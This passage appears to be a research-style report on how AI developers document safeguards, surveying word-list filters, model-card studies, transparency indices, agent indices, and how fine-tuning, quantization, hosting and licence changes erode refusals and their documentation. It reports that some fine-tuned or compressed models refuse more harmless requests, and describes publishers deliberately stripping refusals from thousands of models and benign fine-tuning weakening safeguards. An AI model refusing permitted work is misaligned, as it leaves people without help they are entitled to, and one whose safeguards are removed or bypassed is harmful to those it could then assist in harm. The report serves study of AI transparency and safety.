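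Much of this happened because of the decision to hide the words. Outsiders had to guess the concepts, and the app's author then copied their guesses. If the developers had linked to LAION's file on release day, users could have compared its five special care concepts with the three in the code while the people who knew the reason for the difference were still working on the filter.

Publishing the words would not have prevented every error, because the pseudocode and the code comment are wrong about the filter's logic, which was public from the start. A simple test of the special care rule would have exposed both mistakes.

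### GitHub Copilot's blocked words

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, also shipped with its list in unreadable form. According to NYU's *Banned*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the list contained 1,170 words. Copilot would not produce these words or respond when a programmer's text contained one. The 2021 list included offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

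Copilot contained the words as hashes. A hash is a code that a fixed formula computes from a piece of text. Like Stable Diffusion's embeddings, hashes keep a list out of plain sight while letting a program check against it. They fail differently when outsiders try to reconstruct the list. Similar phrases have similar embeddings, so a wrong guess can look nearly right, as "naked person" did. Similar words normally have unrelated hashes, so a wrong guess usually produces no match at all. (Two different words can occasionally share a short hash, which leads to errors of another kind.)

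GitHub's public description was too general to check against the list. In an FAQ entry from January 2024, GitHub wrote that Copilot has filters to block "offensive language" in prompts and to avoid making suggestions "in sensitive contexts". "Liberal" is not offensive language, but almost any political word could count as a sensitive context. The entry also came more than two years after the list that Dolan-Gavitt examined, and GitHub may have changed the list in between. The evidence proves that GitHub had an unpublished list in 2021, but not that the list contradicted anything GitHub had published.

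Later complaints are even weaker evidence. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an archived GitHub discussion, several programmers report that Copilot stops making suggestions in files that contain words such as "gender" or "sex". One works in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary database fields. Another reported the behaviour as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented".

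The programmers may well be right that a word list was responsible, since they describe the same trigger and such a list had existed. But nobody in the discussion produced the list, and Copilot gave no message distinguishing a deliberate block from a malfunction. One of the first people to reply treated the behaviour as an ordinary bug, wishing the original poster luck with debugging and suggesting workarounds.

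### The word list behind the C4 text collection

Even a list that is public and linked can still leave doubt about which version someone used. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a huge collection of web text that Google prepared and used to train language models, including T5 and Switch Transformer. Google started from an April 2019 copy of the web and removed every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a public list that began at the stock photo company Shutterstock.

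In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the English collection with and without the word list. The collection has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. It disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

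When a word list is used to filter training data, the list in use is whichever version ran when someone built the dataset. An early script on Hugging Face for building C4 downloaded the word list from a web address each time it ran. Two people who ran the script in different years could have removed different pages if the address led to the latest version of the list rather than a fixed one. The script had a version number, 2.3.0, but it applied to the dataset and not to the word list.

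*Hugging Face's Update files from the datasets library (from 1.9.0)* records that the company then replaced the script with a finished copy of the collection, prepared by AllenAI, a research institute. Everyone who downloads this copy gets the same text. The change also deleted a 488-line file of cleaning code and filled in much of the dataset card, which had mostly read "[More Information Needed]". The card refers readers elsewhere for the code.

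C4's card, as shown on Hugging Face, describes the word filter and links to the list's repository, but not to a specific version. Readers who follow the link see today's list, which may differ from the one used to filter C4. This mismatch is suspected but not proven. It is easier to investigate than Copilot's because AllenAI also published the collection without the word filter. A researcher could run an old version of the list on that copy and check whether it removes the same pages that are missing from the filtered one.

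According to the card, the filter removes all documents containing listed words. The deleted code, however, counted a listed word only if it had a character other than the letters a to z on each side, so it did not count a word at the very start of the searched text. This probably made little difference to the collection as a whole, but a person who rebuilt the filter from the card would get slightly different results.

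A later description changes the method much more. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, describe C4's use of the list as flagging any sentence that contains a listed word, whereas C4's makers removed the whole document. They then tested the list sentence by sentence on a newer sample of the web to see whose names disappeared. They found losses of 2.3% for Western men, 4.2% for Western women, 1.6% for men of what they call post-colonial origin, and 3% for women of that origin.

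Those figures are useful for comparing groups under the method tested, but they are of little use for estimating how many mentions C4 itself lost. When a filter removes a document, it also removes every other sentence in it, including those about people who have no connection with the offending word. The paper also misspells Shutterstock as "Shutterstack", which could make the original list harder to find.

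The original list now has a successor with almost the same name. According to *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, nobody maintains the Shutterstock list now, and the new version merges it with many other profanity lists. V2 has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, whereas *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* used 402 words from the original repository. A team that wanted to reproduce C4's filter and downloaded V2 as the up-to-date edition could remove far more text than C4 did, yet report nearly the same list name.

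## How much do developers document about their safeguards?

Several research groups have read large numbers of model cards to see how common poorly documented safeguards are, since the three filters are too few to show this. They found that almost every widely used model comes with some kind of document and that most of these documents mention safety somewhere, but very few explain what the safeguards are or how well they work. The percentages vary a lot between surveys, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

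### Model cards on Hugging Face

In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues published by far the largest survey, an analysis of 32,111 model cards, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It covered cards in general rather than safeguards. According to Chae and colleagues, it found notable gaps in how cards describe a model's limitations and evaluation, the parts that someone building on the model most needs.

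Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85%) had an explicit licence, and only 106 (21.2%) had a use policy. The use policy figure excludes Alibaba's unmentioned policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Including them would raise the share to about 40%.

They also report that 376 models (75.2%) had "safety-specific fields". This figure is the most relevant to safeguards, but it is hard to interpret because the table doesn't define such a field. The researchers add that safety information often appears in a general README file instead of under its own heading.

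Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see what they covered. They drew the keywords from a guide to generative AI risks by NIST, the US standards institute, and sorted them into twelve categories. A model counted toward a category if its documentation contained at least one keyword from that category. The most common categories were information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (256), and harmful bias (183).

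These counts probably overstate how much developers wrote about safety. The weapons category includes every word that starts with "capabilit", and the information security category includes "capabilities". A card that mentions a model's "strong coding capabilities" would therefore count as discussing both weapons and information security, the two most frequent categories. The published counts are per category, not per word, so the size of the effect is unknown.

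Other keywords have the same weakness. "Environment" counts toward environmental impact, but in a model card it may well refer to a Python environment. "Synthetic" counts toward obscene and abusive content, but developers also use it for training data generated by another model. Even a statement that nobody tested the model for bias would count as a mention of bias. The heading of the bias section in Hugging Face's template would also count, even if the author left the section empty.

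The list can also miss descriptions of safeguards, because it consists mostly of words for harms and has no entry for "filter", "refusal", "guardrail" or "safeguard". A developer could explain a filter in detail and gain very few matches. The counts are better read as a rough measure of how much a card covers risk than of how much it covers protection.

Chae and colleagues then compared each model's total keyword count with its downloads and found that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R squared below 0.01). All 500 models were popular, however, so the result can't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones. Keyword counts did vary by developer, with many keywords in Meta's and Google's cards and few in Qwen's. Each company may reuse one house style across its models, in which case the sample holds far fewer than 500 independent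 decisions about what to document.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, avoided some of the problems with keywords by grading how thoroughly 100 Hugging Face model cards covered eleven topics. They marked each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but often only superficially.

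They also found 947 different section names across the cards they studied. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Someone comparing the safeguards of ten models would have to read all ten cards in full, since there is no common heading to search for.

### What the developers of ten popular models reported

Casper and colleagues read fewer documents in more detail. In October 2025 they looked at organisations that had released a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that year, picked the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, and took the most popular model family from each. They then checked the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard or test.

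| What they looked for | Meaning | Families that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused data curation | Keeping harmful material out of the training data | 6 |
| Tampering tests | Checking how well safeguards survive changes to the weights | 1 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Training meant to make safeguards harder to remove | 0 |
| Staged release | Giving limited access before publishing the weights | 0 |
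| Provenance | Ways to trace a model's origin and later changes | 0 |

Of the six mentions of data curation, those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 are one to three sentences long. Those for OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 are a paragraph each, and the one for IBM's Granite 3.3 is a full section. Some of these passages describe safety training at a later stage rather than filtering of the original data, so fewer than six cover filtering. The only entry for tampering tests is for gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published a separate paper.

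Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer lacks the safeguard, and that their table is not a scorecard. They suggest the gaps may exist because developers don't use these techniques much, because they use them without documenting it, or because the techniques don't work well enough yet.

The explanation probably differs by row. The last explanation fits tamper-resistant training well, because current methods offer only limited resistance, according to the same paper's review of the research. Filtering training data is an established practice, so some of the four developers that do not mention it may still be doing it.

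A "no mention" can be misleading. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes, and they recorded "no mention" for Stable Diffusion 1.x in all five columns. But the model shipped with a safety filter, and Stability AI announced a controlled release to researchers twelve days before the public one.

The filter is missing because the survey excluded all filters, on the grounds that anyone who downloads a model can switch them off. For the same reason, the table does not credit Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA for the separate filter models they have published alongside their main models. The controlled release may be missing because the document cited for Stable Diffusion is a 2021 research paper written before any release. The survey researchers were also more interested in technical forms of limited access than in ordinary trial releases.

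### Scores for companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates 13 companies, rather than documents, on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

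Companies scored an average of 32% on the questions about risks and 37% on those about "model mitigations", which are mostly safeguards added after a model's initial training. The answers on mitigations show where disclosure stops:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards it added | 8 |
| Which risk each safeguard is meant to address | 5 |
| Test results showing what effect the safeguards have | 3 |
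| The code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 0 |

The three companies with test results were Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The 37% average for mitigations includes a fifth question, about how companies protect the model's weights from theft. This question concerns company security, not safeguards on what the model does. Without that question, the average falls to about 31%.

Companies scored much higher on "downstream mitigations", averaging 75%. These questions mostly cover protections for people who build on a model or use it at work, such as recommended defences against attacks and guidance on responsible use. The reason is probably commercial, since a business that puts a model into its own product takes on some of the risk and will ask about it. But advice on which filters to add does not tell a customer what the company's own filters already block.

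The average score across all 100 questions was 58 in 2024, so it appears to have fallen by about 17 points in a year. However, Stanford University (2025) cautioned in its announcement that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. The list of companies also changed. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower scores, but they were also answering harder questions.

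Individual disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained that the company enforced its use policy with automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. Wan and colleagues found much less on enforcement in the card for o3, a later model. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the categories of behaviour that the company wanted the model to avoid. Meta published neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

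A company's score also depends on how much work it puts into the Index. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they used the reports to publish some information for the first time. The scores describe practice in 2025, since they are for models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

Mamirov and colleagues tried a much cheaper way of scoring, which cost less than $3 in total. They had software search the web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models then voted on how complete it was. Large developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models lost 148 points in total for missing information about deceptive behaviour. That topic is worth four points per model, so if the total uses the same scale, they lost about three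 quarters of the 200 points available.

The paper reports no check of the votes against human scoring, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Its scale also gives little weight to safeguards. The section on risk mitigations makes up 4% of the score, compared with 45% for safety test results and information about critical risks. A developer could leave out all its mitigations and still score 96% if it documented everything else the scale covers.

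*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a newer comparison. It checked 39 models from 13 providers against 21 questions based on the documentation requirements in the EU's AI Act. The average score was 64%. The highest went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers designed it with the Act in mind. The 64% covers documentation as a whole, and the questions differ from the Index's, so it doesn't show that companies have become more open since 2025.

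### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's database, often with little supervision. Documenting safeguards matters more for agents because they can do damage without a person first acting on their answers. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first survey of agents, found ample information about what agents could do but little about safety.

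The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covered fewer agents in more depth. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no information for 17% of all entries and 56% of the safety entries (135 of 240). Safety information was missing most often for business agents (66% of entries) and least often for chat-based agents (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

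Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails, and 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests. Only four had their own system card, although one of the paper's case studies gives the number as two.

An agent with an empty entry may still have safeguards. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They also recorded only what was specific to the agent, so the entries leave out the refusals trained into the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that nearly all of the agents run on. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

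The entry for HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, is filled in but contains little detail. HubSpot names the firm that tested Breeze's security but does not publish the test's methods or results. It also names the safety tool that protects the model, but customers can't tell from this which requests the tool blocks.

### Where the surveys disagree

All of these surveys measure documentation, but they reward different things. In each of them, a developer can also earn credit without explaining a safeguard:

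| Survey | What the researchers assessed | How they assessed it | What can earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 open-weight models | Keywords, policies and licences | Using the word "capabilities" |
| Casper and colleagues | 10 model families | Reading for five safeguards or tests | One sentence saying that someone filtered the data |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, then 50 models | Grades for depth, then votes by language models | Test results with no word on mitigations |
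| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | 100 yes-or-no questions | A list of safeguards with no test results |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | 45 entries from public documents | The name of a safety tool |

The same company can therefore look good in one survey and bad in another. Meta's cards rank among the highest for safety keywords, and Mamirov and colleagues place Meta in their top group. But Wan and colleagues gave Meta zero on all five questions about model mitigations. This may be partly because they scored only Llama 4, while the keyword survey included older Meta models. The results are also compatible, since a company can write a lot about risks but little about what it did to reduce them.

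The gap is even larger for xAI, which scored about 80% in Mamirov and colleagues' survey and 14 out of 100 in the Index. Different weights can't explain all of it, because xAI also scored zero on the Index's questions about risks and model mitigations. Timing probably explains some of it, since the Index assessed Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1. xAI published that card in November 2025, and it covers refusals and resistance to attacks at length, so xAI may have improved its documentation within a few months. Some of the difference could also come from lenient scoring by the language models.

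Despite these differences, the surveys agree that developers describe a model's capabilities more fully than its risks, and that they say a safeguard exists more often than they show that it works. They also agree that documentation varies widely by company. Wan and colleagues found, for instance, that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about anything else. IBM and AI21 Labs scored far above average, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the best-known developers of open-weight models, all scored below it.

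The samples lean toward prominent models and prominent companies, which have more staff to write documentation. Documentation may well be worse on average for less popular models, especially copies and modified versions whose publishers did not train the original.

### Why no survey can tell whether a description is true

None of these researchers checked developers' descriptions against the safeguards themselves. Staufer and colleagues say they did no experimental testing, and Casper and colleagues did not judge the substance of what they read. The scores measure whether a developer wrote something down, so a false description can earn as much credit as a true one. A survey that grades depth would give more credit to a detailed false description than to a short true one.

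The model card for Stable Diffusion's generator explains the safety filter, so someone grading cards for completeness would have had good reason to give it credit. But the explanation contains errors, which the grader could have discovered only by reading the code.

Checking many descriptions for accuracy would be much harder than counting them. Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 reading documents about 50 models. Testing 50 models would mean running each one, with its filters in place, on requests chosen to match its developer's descriptions. Many descriptions are also too vague to test. Chae and colleagues complain of developers who warn in safety sections that a model "may generate harmful content" without reporting what they tested or how the model failed. They propose a standard safety card and suggest that future research develop automated checks of safety claims against a model's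 behaviour.

The three companies that publish test results for their safeguards come closest to making claims that outsiders could check, but none of them publishes the code and prompts behind all its results. If an outside researcher measures a lower refusal rate than a company reported, the company's figure may be wrong, the safeguard may have changed since the test, or the researcher may have asked different questions.

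## What happens to safeguards and their documentation when a model is copied or modified?

The surveys mostly cover well-known models as their developers released them, but many models in circulation are modified copies. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced their descent through the links that publishers record. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. In other model families, some models were nearly 40 generations removed from the original.

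Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that Alibaba released in April 2025, is a convenient one to follow. Any trained refusals come with every download, but Alibaba's separate filter models and a system prompt do not. The download does include a model card and a permissive licence, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, list the card as having no safety note. After that, the model may go through several more steps:

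| Step | Safeguards in the weights | Safeguards outside the weights | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the repository | Unchanged | Files in the repository come along, separate filters do not | The card and licence as they were that day |
| Someone fine-tunes the model | May weaken or strengthen | The new publisher decides what to include | A new card, often a short one |
| Someone compresses the result | Often similar, sometimes very different | The new package may have its own default settings | Another card, or a link to an earlier one |
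| A company hosts it | Those of the version the company runs | The company's own filters and system prompt | The company's product pages |

### How the documentation gets lost

A plain copy, or fork, does the least damage because the weights stay the same, but it doesn't receive later corrections. If Alibaba fixes an error in its model card, the copy keeps the old text, much as copies of Stable Diffusion's filter kept its unfilled model card.

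A fine-tuned model usually gets a new model card. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", probably because fine-tuning software also writes a card. Such software can fill in the training settings, but it has no information about whether the model still refuses what its parent refused.

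A model card for an unchanged copy can be short, since a link to the parent's card would be enough. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so someone has to test the new model rather than rely on the parent's safety results.

Han and Takahashi's figures suggest that few publishers report doing so. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) of four popular small models, including Qwen3-1.7B. They searched the cards for relevant keywords, and a language model then judged what the remaining cards explained:

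| What the card explains | Cards | Share of 2,688 |
|---|---|---|
| The task the fine-tune is for | 1,067 | 40% |
| The training method | 1,060 | 39% |
| The training dataset | 362 | 13% |
| Anything about safety aims or measures | 147 | 5% |

For Qwen3-1.7B alone, 41 of 562 derivatives had safety information. The true number may be higher, because the keyword search could have missed cards with unusual wording. But the researchers also counted safety information broadly. They list one of the models they went on to test as having a safety note because its card says its maker removed the refusals.

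Other publishers make the same announcement. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models, published between January 2024 and March 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier counted 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models, or under 2%. Both counts depend on recognising these models, which is easiest when the publisher advertises the change. Those models are better documented than most in one narrow sense, because a company that downloads one by mistake could have learned of the change from the model card. It would have no such warning about a model that lost some of its refusals by accident.

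This documentation decay can happen without anyone deleting or falsifying a record. Each publisher describes their own change and assumes that the earlier card covers the rest. A company at the end of the chain may then find a card about file sizes, which links to one about training on programming problems, which links to Alibaba's card. Alibaba's card has no safety note.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

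Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers are unaware of this. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned several chat models on 5,000 real customer-support messages about bookings. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share of firm refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. A developer making a booking assistant would probably not expect this, and testing how well the assistant handled bookings would not have revealed it.

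Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. Han and Takahashi compared seven public fine-tunes of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's own chat version. On a 100-point safety scale, the fine-tunes scored about 3 points lower on average, ranging from 14 points lower to 6 points higher. (The paper reports an average loss of 4.9 points, which also includes Meta's raw model before safety training.) The four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B were no less safe on average. Their main fault was refusing more harmless requests.

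The model cards were a poor guide to these results. The lowest-scoring Llama fine-tune was trained on an NVIDIA content-safety dataset and its card mentions content safety, while the highest-scoring one's card has no safety note. This may be partly because the researchers compared the lowest-scoring model with the wrong parent. Its name and scores suggest that its maker started from Meta's raw model, which scored 17 points below the chat version. If so, fine-tuning made the model slightly safer.

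The small average loss may also be partly due to the test conditions. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This is a fair way to compare models, but a company that downloads a fine-tuned model does not get that prompt. Even the model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 2 points below Meta's chat version. Either the removal had worked badly or the prompt was making up for much of what the weights had lost.

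Two studies of medical models show how hard it can be to say whether a fine-tune is safer than its parent:

| Fine-tuned model | Answering high-risk medical questions | Controlling a robotic health attendant |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Much less safe than its parent | Safer than its general-purpose counterpart |
| Aloe | Much safer than its parent | Less safe than its general-purpose counterpart |

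The middle column comes from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), where UltraMedical's rate of unsafe answers was 60 percentage points above its parent's and Aloe's was 36 points below. The right-hand column comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found that seven were safer, the number expected by chance.

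Aloe's opposite results may again be due to which parent model it was compared with. The first study used Meta's raw Llama 3.1, which gave unsafe answers about 60% of the time, leaving plenty of room to improve. Aloe's makers had also included safety examples in the medical training data. A comparison with Meta's finished chat model could easily have found Aloe less safe. The choice of parent doesn't explain UltraMedical's results, where the difference between answering questions and directing a robot may matter more.

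The largest of these studies, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that a model often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup also shifted safety scores. A model card that reports one safety score from one run is therefore weak evidence of a fine-tuned model's safety, though still better than the parent model's score.

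The effect of fine-tuning on safeguards can also depend on language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages. In some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before. A developer who fine-tunes a model in one language and retests it only in English could miss such a change.

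### Compressed versions

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that it fits on a laptop or a phone. People tend to think of the result as the same model in a smaller file, and average refusal rates seem to support this view. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models 250 harmless requests from a test of excessive caution. The models refused 18.6% of them at full precision, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits.

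Individual models changed much more than the average, and in both directions. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 22 percentage points, while the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 15 points. Two other models also changed significantly, one refusing more and the other less. No model changed significantly at 8 bits.

These figures cover only harmless requests, so they don't show whether the compressed models also became more willing to help with harmful ones. They also come from very small models, and larger models' refusal rates may change less. But *Silent Alarm* (2026), in a short review of earlier research, likewise concludes that compression can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. A publisher who compresses a model can't assume that its refusal rate stays the same, even without further training.

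### The same model at different hosts

Many people pay a company to run an open-weight model instead of downloading it, and they can often choose between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 hosting companies, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3/R1 models in late 2025. It reports that a model with the same name could differ between hosts in speed, how much text it accepted and how it reported errors. The paper mentions that hosts may also add different "safety wrappers" but does not measure them. The research team runs a service that routes requests between hosts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hosts differ.

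*Model Equality Testing* (2024), an older audit, tested whether answers from 31 paid services in summer 2024 matched those from the original weights of four Llama models. Some of the services, which came from nine companies, failed the test, and some gave answers further from the original's than a different language model's would have been. Only two companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Together.ai said it compressed models, and Fireworks AI said it reused stored answers for similar requests. The test used ordinary prompts, such as Wikipedia text and programming problems, so it can't show whether refusals also differed.

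Researchers found the most direct evidence of a host's own safeguard by accident. For *Code as a Weapon* (2026), they asked several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, to classify requests for malicious code. They reached gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company, whose filter rejected 123 of the requests before the model received them, including 115 of the 520 in one collection. Harmless messages to the same model went through.

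The researchers could identify the filter because the host returned an error code for content policy violations. If it had returned a polite refusal in ordinary text, they might well have attributed the refusal to gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's model card would not have helped them, because the filter belonged to the host. The researchers also warn that the number of blocked requests may change whenever the host revises its filter.

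According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), no software test available to customers can reliably catch a host that is determined to hide a model substitution. A difference in answers doesn't prove a substitution either. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which the same weights with the same settings produced different outputs on different serving software. If a hosted Qwen model refuses less than the downloaded one, the cause could be compression, another version of the model, a different system prompt or the serving software, and the customer usually cannot find out which.

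### Rules that do not travel with the model

Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen is lost as soon as someone copies a model, because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Most Qwen models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute a work. The licence lists what people must do when they pass the work on, and Chae and colleagues argue that this list is exhaustive and leaves no room for a separate set of forbidden uses. A company could therefore publish a fine-tuned Qwen model, comply fully with the licence and never tell its customers that Alibaba has a policy. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, the researchers add, and a Qwen download doesn't include even a link to the policy.

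Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which restricts certain uses. But Laufer and colleagues found that when a derivative of a Gemma model has a different licence, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, and neither contains those restrictions. Across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models of all kinds, about 15% had different licences, and most changes were from a more restrictive licence to a more permissive one.

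Even more is lost when developers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into software on GitHub and found that developers dropped restrictive licence clauses in 35.5% of cases. Licences written specifically for AI models, which often forbid certain uses, survived in 0.4% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts that survival rate at 4.2%.

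Some of these cases may not be breaches. Jewitt and colleagues looked for code that loads a model by name, and an application can do that without containing a copy of the model. But the practical effect is similar, because a person who reads only the application's licence won't learn that some uses of the model it loads are forbidden.

Carelessness probably explains a lot of this, since publishers neglect easy obligations too. Permissive licences typically require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found both in 3.2% of 4,077 models with permissive labels.

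### Hidden heritage

Even a complete set of model cards and licences might not explain why a model refuses a request. Developers often train one model on the answers of another, and the second model can pick up the first's refusal behaviour along with its knowledge. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem, because users can't tell which earlier system a model's safety behaviour came from.

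Sushi-Coder, for example, is a programming model fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B. Its card lists two training datasets, one of which has "claude-4.5-opus" in its name, which suggests that it contains answers from Anthropic's Claude. If Sushi-Coder refuses a request, the refusal may come from Alibaba's original training, from Claude's answers, or from the other dataset. The link to its base model on Hugging Face shows only that the weights came from Qwen.

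Sushi-Coder's publisher named the datasets, but only 13% of the 2,688 derivatives in the table had cards that explained the training data. DeepSeek was also open about its R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose name shows that the company trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from R1. Han and Takahashi found 549 derivatives of that model, which all start from a mixture of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's choices about what to refuse.

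The recorded links between a model and its parent can be wrong. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that, even without bad intent, a publisher may forget to name the parent, name the wrong one, or re-upload somebody else's model without its history. It also notes that fine-tuned models tend to inherit their parents' weaknesses. A builder who has the wrong parent on record may therefore never hear about a flaw that affects their product.

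Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. These methods could fill in a missing link or correct a mistaken one, but they might not reveal whose answers a model had learned to imitate.

### The case for free modification

Supporters of open release would object that much of this is intended. Developers publish weights so that other people can change them, and a model that nobody could alter would be far less useful. Some changes improve safety, and Aloe's makers seem to have achieved this for medical questions. A hospital may also have good reasons to want fewer refusals than a children's app, for instance when its staff ask about lethal doses.

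Open weights also make independent safety research possible. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outside researchers study a model close to the frontier. Han and Takahashi were able to compare fine-tuned models with their parent models because they could download both, and the 2024 audit of hosting companies relied on Meta's public weights as its reference. Outside researchers could not run the same comparison on a model hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic.

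Chae and colleagues expect some researchers to object that new requirements would burden them and slow open science. They reply that disclosure adds little burden and leaves people free to modify models as they like. The objection is a strong argument against locking models down, but a much weaker one against documenting changes.

Whether a modified model's safeguards are documented depends on what its publisher has to disclose. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a typical fine-tune took about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop. The paper recommends that anyone releasing a fine-tuned model repeat the safety tests in every language it will serve and have a native speaker read a sample of the answers. This could easily take longer than the training. A company selling a medical assistant can reasonably be expected to do it. A student sharing a weekend project probably won't, but could still name the parent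 model and say that nobody has retested the new model's refusals.

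## When are safeguards in hosted AI services hidden from users?

Users of a hosted model depend on the company's documents and on what the service tells them as they work. A company discloses a safeguard by stating somewhere in writing that it exists, which a business needs to know when choosing a model. The service gives notice by telling a user when the safeguard has affected a particular answer, which the user needs to know when deciding whether to trust that answer. The hidden limit in the first version of Claude Fable 5 was disclosed, but the service did not tell users when it affected their answers.

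### The safeguard missing from the launch post

In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic described classifiers that screened requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It said that flagged requests visibly fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

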